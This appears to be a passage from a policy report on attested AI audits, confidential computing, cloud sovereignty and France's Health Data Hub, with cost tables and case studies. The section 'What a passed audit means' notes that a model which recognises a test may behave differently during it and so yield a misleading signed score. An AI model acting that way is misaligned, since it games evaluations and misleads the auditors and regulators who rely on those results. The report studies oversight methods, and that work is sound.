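2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the environment's attestation. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and the code that scores the answers. The environment runs the test and produces one overall result. It publishes a signed record that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test.
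3. **Use.** A member of the public connects to an environment that will load only a model with the right hash. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the question, the model and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can take the record to a regulator.

Neither side sees the other's secrets, and the public can check that the model it uses is the one that passed the audit. This check would be valuable even if everyone trusted the auditor, because companies have sometimes tested one version of a product and sold another.

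#### What the prototype cost

The researchers tried the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, stored with 4 bits per weight. They ran it in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment, which at the time meant using an ordinary processor. Three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, tested general knowledge, summary quality and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same model without an enclave, once on the same number of processor cores and once on a machine with the same hourly price. They also ran a version with 16 bits per weight on a graphics processor.

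| | Enclave | No enclave, same cores | No enclave, same hourly price | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens (word pieces) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

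The enclave gave roughly the same test results as the unprotected processors. The graphics processor scored higher on the knowledge and summary tests, but it ran the more precise version of the model and could process more text at a time.

The enclave was 10% slower than an unprotected machine with the same cores. It cost more than twice as much per token because it needed a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the enclave. The paper's introduction puts the enclave at 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, but that number matches the *unprotected* processor ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). For the enclave, the prices give

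$5.80 ÷ $0.12 ≈ 48

At the enclave's speed, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. The graphics processor would need about eight minutes.

Most of this gap comes from using an ordinary processor, so the prototype is a poor guide to what an attested audit would cost now. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version on confidential graphics processors might have an overhead of about five times. Newer measurements show much less. Even if confidential mode cut speed by 63%, the graphics processor cost would rise only from $0.12 to about $0.32 per 100,000 tokens, assuming the same hourly rate. With the slowdown measured on Blackwell, it would hardly change. Schnabl and colleagues also thought that confidential mode couldn't combine several graphics processors, but the eight-chip tests have since shown that it can.

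#### What a passed audit means

Cheaper hardware won't make the tests better. Three short benchmarks can't establish that a model is safe, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. If it does, an attested test would produce a signed record of a misleading score. Agents are even harder to test, because they may need tools and internet access that an isolated environment is supposed to block.

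A subtler weakness of the optional preparation step is that the signed record shows that the small version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. If the developer audits the small version and sells the full one, the public has to assume that the extra precision adds no dangers. Confidential graphics processors reduce the need for this step because larger models fit on them without compression.

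The strongest argument for attestable audits is that the developer, which has plenty of staff and computing power, could run and pay for the audit. The regulator, which is short of both, would only need to approve the test and check the signed record. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future AI laws could explicitly endorse such methods.

### Evidence about a single decision

An audit shows how a model did on a set of questions, but a patient who has been refused a treatment wants to know whether the hospital used the approved model on the right medical record. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar problem in public research funding. An agency that uses AI to help score applications wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant should be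 able to find out whether the agency followed those rules.

Bicakci's proposed system creates a signed record for each application. The record contains hashes of the original document and of the cleaned-up text that went into the model, identifies the model and the scoring rules, and gives the time and the result. An appeals board could then check, without seeing the model's weights, that the agency had used the declared model and hadn't altered the application or the score afterwards.

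A hospital could keep the same kind of record for its treatment adviser. The record would help a patient whose file someone had mixed up with another patient's, or whose hospital had quietly switched to a cheaper model. It wouldn't help a patient whom the approved model had judged wrongly, because attestation, as Bicakci puts it, "does not certify that the model made a good decision". The EU AI Act and most other laws cover the quality of decisions as well as correct procedure, so regulators would still need doctors to review a sample of cases and statisticians to look for bias.

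### Who inspects the code and the chips?

A hash is useful only if someone has examined the software behind it. For a service like WhatsApp's, the examiner has to read the source code, confirm that the running program came from it, and repeat the work after every update. Reproducible builds would make this easier, but Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards them and not fully achieved them. AI companies may also refuse to publish the software that runs their models, since it contains many of the techniques that make the models fast. A regulator could examine it confidentially, but then the public would have to trust the regulator.

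#### Work outside the environment

An attestation describes one environment, not the whole chip or data centre. An operator could run an approved program in one environment and an unapproved one next to it, and the attestation for the approved program would look the same. Gloria Z considers this the biggest gap between protecting a customer and policing an operator, and illustrates it with a data centre of 10,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of them, they would reach 10^24 operations in

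10^24 ÷ (100 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

At a more realistic 40% utilisation it would take about 290 days. Ansari thinks a run of this size might be enough for a very capable model, so even a small hidden share could matter.

To close the gap, a regulator would have to account for every chip. It could compare the work the operator declared with the facility's power use, or rerun a random sample of jobs in a confidential environment to see whether they match the declaration. Nobody has yet shown that these methods together can account for all the chips in a large data centre.

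Agents cause a related problem because, as Forough and colleagues explain, protecting the model doesn't protect the other parts of an agent, such as its stored memories and the outside services it calls. A hospital's agent might run in a flawless confidential environment and then look up a patient's symptoms on an ordinary website. The website's owner would see the question even if the regulator had an attestation for every part that runs in the confidential environment.

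#### Trusting the manufacturer

Attestation also moves trust from the operator to the chip maker. Whoever controls a manufacturer's root keys, which are used to certify the keys in individual chips, could sign a valid attestation for software that never ran. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American. That may not matter to a hospital in Ohio, but a European regulator would be relying on companies subject to US law. In a treaty between the United States and China, neither side would likely accept evidence that depended only on the other's manufacturers.

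Apple reduces the risk by requiring at least two independent vendors to vouch for the most sensitive components in Google's cloud, so a thief would have to compromise both. This offers less protection against a government that has power over both vendors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware and letting each party choose which result to believe. But the developer would have to load its weights onto each maker's hardware, and a flaw in any of it could leak the weights.

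Researchers have also broken such protections through physical access to machines and through side channels, the indirect traces that a computation leaves. Nvidia's threat model excludes both kinds of attack. A hospital that only wants to keep out a curious administrator can probably accept these exclusions, because guards and locked cages also protect the machine. A regulator has more reason to worry, because the guards work for the operator, which may want to deceive the regulator.

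Openly published chip designs would let outsiders check more for themselves. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products use them. An inspector could study such a design but would still need to confirm that the factory had built the chip to match.

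## What is gained and lost in security and privacy

A controlled cloud usually protects data and models better than a small organisation could by itself, but it also gathers many organisations' secrets in one place. An attacker who gets in can take far more than they could from a single organisation, such as a hospital. The operator's own staff, or a government with power over the operator, may be able to get at those secrets without breaking in. Supervision also reduces privacy, because the operator has to keep records about its customers. Confidential computing can hide the contents of the work, but somebody still controls the logins and software updates and can shut the service down.

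| Party | Better protected against | More exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Outside hackers, stray copies, other customers of the cloud | The operator's administrators, and governments that can give the operator orders |
| AI developers | Thieves who want the model weights | An operator that learns their plans and may be a competitor |
| Cloud customers, such as a hospital | The weaknesses of their own security | Price rises, outages and records of their business |
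| The public | Large-scale misuse that nobody notices | Breaches that affect many organisations at once, and abuse of central control |

### Small servers and rich targets

A large operator can isolate customers from one another, patch all its machines soon after someone finds a flaw, and pay specialists to watch the network day and night. If researchers work inside the facility, fewer copies of the data end up on laptops. The operator's logs help investigators reconstruct what an intruder did.

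In early 2021, hackers broke into Exchange Server, the version of Microsoft's email software that organisations run on their own machines. The flaws didn't affect Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs for its customers. Microsoft released fixes in March, but in April the FBI still had to get a court's permission to delete the hackers' tools from hundreds of American servers whose owners hadn't removed them. Hospitals with their own private clouds have to do this emergency work themselves, and many would do it late.

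In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, the digital passes that show a server that a user has already signed in. They used it to forge tokens and get into the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations on Microsoft's hosted email service, including the US commerce secretary's. A break-in at one hospital's server room could not have opened accounts at so many organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should already have retired it.

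The panel's findings also show that central logs help only those who have access to them. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that came only with a more expensive subscription. A regulator that relies on an operator's logs would need its own right to see them.

Customers can also leave a well-run cloud open to attack. In 2019 a former Amazon engineer got past a badly configured firewall that the bank Capital One used in Amazon's cloud, and copied data on about 100 million Americans. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million, partly because it hadn't properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud. A hospital that rents from a professional operator therefore still needs staff who understand the system.

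Administrators are a different danger, because they need powerful access to do their jobs. In *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025), France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, examined Place, the website where companies bid for French government contracts. A French company hosted the site, but the agency in charge chose a Canadian group's subsidiary to maintain the software, and members of parliament feared that the contractor could read confidential bids. The agency replied that the contractor would normally see only invented test data, and that any access to real data would be temporary, limited and logged. It later chose a French company for maintenance. The limits on access that the agency described would be sensible in any controlled cloud, whatever the contractor's nationality.

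### The records that supervision creates

Customer checks add verified identities to the billing records that operators already keep. The 2024 US proposal would also have given the government some information about foreign customers.

Privacy advocates object to such rules because thieves can steal the new records and officials can later use them for other purposes. A dissident who rents a small server under a false name would also lose an important protection. Cloud companies object that checking someone who spends $20 a month may cost more than the customer brings in, and that foreigners may prefer a supplier that doesn't report to Washington. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American operators to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

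Heim and colleagues' answer is to check only customers who use enough computing for frontier AI, whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. These customers are companies, which have a much weaker claim to anonymity than a dissident does and can afford the paperwork. For the same reason, Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition. Their answer is convincing for large training runs. It would have spared nearly everyone the 2024 proposal covered, but it would also miss developers who get strong results from smaller runs.

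Screening by size doesn't work for inference, because a request for help with a weapon is no larger than a request for a recipe. If a regulator registers the training of the hospital's treatment adviser, the register gains one entry about one company. If the hospital uses the model for 1,000 patients a day and the host logs every request, the log will contain 365,000 medical queries after a year. Ansari cites research by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to supervising computing power, and finds these obstacles greater for inference because monitoring individual queries directly affects users. Ansari adds that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

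Governments have imposed similar duties before. Heim and colleagues mention laws that make cloud companies report child abuse material and communications companies keep data on their customers' activities. But in 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a European law requiring companies to retain everyone's communications data, because the law interfered too much with people's private lives. A European law that required hosts to keep everyone's AI conversations would probably meet the same objection.

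Monitoring does benefit the public. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Anthropic noticed the group's hacking and closed its accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running an open model on its own machines. A host can reduce the loss of privacy by having software screen requests, storing only the suspicious ones, and deleting those after a fixed time. Users would have to trust the host to do this or rely on hardware that can prove that it does.

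### Why a server's location doesn't settle who can demand the data

Microsoft once refused to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act. A valid warrant or similar order now covers any data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, wherever the servers are.

The Cour des comptes lists two other American powers that apply to data stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. The other is a 1981 presidential order on intelligence. Some companies publish roughly how many demands they receive, but the auditors still find the procedures very opaque. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry that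 he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

France has tried to deal with the problem through ownership rules. Its cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under a standard called SecNumCloud. The current version requires the operator to have its head office in the EU and to do most of its administration and maintenance in Europe. No single non-European shareholder may own more than 24% of the operator, and together they may own no more than 39%. A subsidiary of Microsoft or Google therefore can't qualify, even if all its servers are in France.

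The ownership limits reduce the risk but don't remove it, because American courts can also claim jurisdiction over a European company that does enough business in the United States. The limits also don't protect data from European governments. A French operator has to obey French warrants, so the limits may not reassure a patient who distrusts the French police.

French law also leaves ministries room to avoid the standard. Since May 2024 the state has had to use protected hosting for data that the law treats as secret and whose breach could harm public order, public safety, health, life or intellectual property. According to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the government has no common guidance on which data are sensitive enough. The education ministry used the two conditions to justify keeping staff records with an American company, although the auditors had no doubt that those records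 were sensitive. Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*, reports that the rules for hosting the data that French hospitals collect for research don't always require the highest level of sovereignty either.

The EU's health data regulation mainly governs where data is stored. Hela Ghariani, the director of France's Health Data Hub, told a parliamentary inquiry that France had pushed for stricter hosting rules but obtained only a requirement to keep the data in Europe, with an exception for some countries whose privacy laws the EU accepts (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2026). The inquiry's chairman asked what France would do if a country such as Hungary adopted only the minimum. Ghariani expects France to refuse to send data to countries with weaker protection, and courts to decide whether it can refuse. If many countries did the same, developers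 would have trouble training a model on records from across Europe.

Even a rule about where data must stay is harder to follow than it sounds. Kakkad and colleagues point out that the rule applies during retries, monitoring and emergency switches to other machines, as well as in normal operation. A service that keeps patient records in France but sends its error logs to a support team in Seattle may have exported some of those records.

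### Keys, logins and updates

An operator can own every server in a building and still depend on a foreign company to keep them working. A login system can lock users out, and the 2023 attack on Microsoft showed that anyone who holds the system's keys can get into accounts wherever the mail is stored.

The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025. He then lost access to many online services, and Google confirmed that he could no longer use its services even privately, according to Theatrum Belli, a French defence site. The court has since begun switching to OpenDesk, a German open-source office suite. The inquiry that heard Guillou also considered Anthropic's withdrawal of its latest models at Washington's request. According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the "kill switch" is no longer only a hypothesis.

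Software updates create a slower kind of dependence. Two French ventures, S3NS (set up by Thales with Google) and Bleu (set up by Orange and Capgemini with Microsoft), offer American cloud technology under French control. Each is a French company that keeps its customers' data in France, in data centres separate from its American partner's, which should make it much harder for an American court to get the data. But if the American government stopped Google or Microsoft from supplying updates, the French operators would have to run software with a growing number of known flaws.

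Operators without an American partner can have a similar problem. In July 2025 the list of SecNumCloud services included one from the French company OVHcloud "powered by VMware", American software that divides a server into several virtual ones. The French government's digital directorate advised ministries not to rush to replace VMware, because moving would take a lot of work and the alternatives offered few extra benefits.

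A hospital can reduce these risks by keeping its own encryption keys and a recent copy of its data elsewhere. A regulator could also have the operator disconnect from its foreign suppliers for a day to see what stops working. The regulator would learn more from this drill than from a certificate about who owns the company.

### France's Health Data Hub

France created the Health Data Hub in 2019 to give researchers and companies access to national health data, partly so that they could train AI. The hub was meant to hold a full copy of the main national database, which is mostly health insurance records. The health ministry wanted it to open quickly and considered French clouds less capable than American ones, so the hub rented space on Microsoft's Azure through an existing government purchasing contract. Officials described this as temporary.

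In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the agreement under which companies sent personal data to the United States. That year the health minister promised to leave Microsoft. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) recounts how the government went years without keeping that promise. In early 2026 a decree needed to apply the 2024 hosting law was more than a year late.

The data protection authority, CNIL, never allowed the whole database to be transferred to Azure because it feared that the American authorities could access the data, according to Boursorama's *Les données de santé françaises vont quitter les serveurs de Microsoft*. The national health insurance fund therefore had to prepare data separately for each project, and made more than 300 extractions in 2024. The Cour des comptes concluded that the choice of Azure, which was meant to save time, had slowed the hub down.

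| Where | Time to get health data |
|---|---|
| France, average before 2024 | 18 months |
| France in 2024, by the hub's own figures | 4 months, not counting CNIL's review |
| Finland | 6–11 months |
| UK Biobank, 2022 | Under 4 months |
| Germany | 3 months planned |

The French figures suggest that hosting was only part of the problem. CNIL's reviews took 65 days on average in 2024, bringing the total to about six months, similar to Finland's best times. France achieved this while the hub was still on Azure, by lending hub staff to the insurance fund and letting the hub sign contracts itself. These administrative changes may have saved more time than moving to a new cloud will.

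In March 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that American law posed a risk but found the hub's safeguards sufficient, according to Next's *Scaleway remporte l'hébergement des données de santé à la place de Microsoft*. The government had already decided to leave Microsoft, though no court had required it to. On 23 April the hub, officially the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), announced that it had chosen the French company Scaleway. The hub expects to have its own copy of the database between the end of 2026 and early 2027.

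Ghariani told the Assemblée nationale that the hub and Scaleway still have to find ways round missing features, because none of the eight companies that made offers met all of the more than 350 technical requirements. The copy also needs a security audit and CNIL's approval. Azure, which hosts more than 250 projects, will keep running for another 12 to 18 months, so some French health data may stay with Microsoft until the second half of 2027. When the hub chose Scaleway, the company did not yet have the SecNumCloud certificate.

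Once the hub receives its copy of the database, its staff will be able to prepare data themselves instead of sending code to the insurance fund. CNIL and an ethics committee will still have to approve projects. Patients will be better protected against American warrants, but attackers will also have a second complete copy of the database to try to steal.

An AFP story in Vidal's *Entrepôts de données de santé* reports that in November 2026 the auditors judged the hub "far below" its original ambitions and found that it had failed to bring together hospitals and other holders of health data. The change of cloud won't fix that failure.

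### What it costs

The best figures on price come from the Cour des comptes, which cites estimates that a certified SecNumCloud service costs 25–40% more than the same company's ordinary service. A hospital that spends €1 million a year on ordinary cloud services would pay €250,000–400,000 more for certified ones. Customers may also have to build features that an ordinary cloud includes.

Piste, a French government system that passes data between public services, moved from the state's own data centres to a SecNumCloud service. The move allows a before-and-after comparison.

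| | State data centres | SecNumCloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Running and hosting, per year | €0.52 million | €2.85 million |
| Availability | 99% | 99.9% |
| Capacity | – | Twice as large |
| Finance ministry staff needed | 3.85 full-time posts | 0.7 full-time posts |

The annual cost rose more than fivefold, though the auditors put the increase for hosting alone at 2.5 times. Part of the extra money paid for higher availability. A system with 99% availability can be down for about 88 hours a year, and one with 99.9% for about nine. A hospital might pay for that improvement even if it weren't concerned about American warrants. The state's own cloud couldn't have met the demand. The agency also considered it for a new invoicing portal and found it too small and not reliable enough.

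The Health Data Hub expects a smaller difference. Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest, and Ghariani told the inquiry that simulations showed no substantial change in running costs. But the hub has to pay for two clouds during the move, and in April it had not yet discussed the price of reserving capacity. Reservations matter for AI because chips may not be available on demand, but customers pay for reserved chips even when they are idle.

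Strict ownership rules leave customers with fewer suppliers. In July 2025 only nine companies offered certified services, with 16 services between them. Certification can cost an operator €1–2 million and take about 18 months. The French state gave roughly 20 projects €3.6 million in total, or about €180,000 each, which would cover only 9–18% of the cost. Governments can't easily create a competitor either. In 2011 France launched a €150 million plan for a sovereign cloud. By 2017 both companies it had backed had failed to reach their goals, and the state had lost €38 million.

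AI developers have an even narrower choice, because a rule that excludes American operators also excludes most of the world's AI chips. Confidential computing could let European customers use those chips without exposing their data, but it may also strengthen the companies that own them. *Enclaves in the Clouds*, by Singh, Cobbe and colleagues, argues that the technology favours cloud providers because it attracts cautious customers who would otherwise stay away, and that it could reinforce the dominance of the largest providers. The paper also notes that encrypted personal data usually still count as personal data under EU law, so buying the technology doesn't end a hospital's legal duties.

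Customers also find it hard to leave a cloud once they have adapted their software to it. Moving the Place tender website to a certified service would have taken about 20 months and 1,500–2,000 working days, according to the agency's 2022 estimate. The Health Data Hub planned for a change of supplier from the start and still needed more than six years to choose a new one, though mostly for political reasons. A regulator that requires controlled clouds should also require operators to help customers leave, because otherwise operators can raise prices for customers who can't easily switch.

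Delays hurt small developers most. A large company can work on something else for 18 months, but a start-up with one product has to keep paying its staff and may run out of money before it gets any patient data. Private applicants made about 100 requests a year for French health data between 2018 and 2020, but only 54 in 2022, a drop the auditors blame on the long waits. Requests returned to nearly 100 in 2023.
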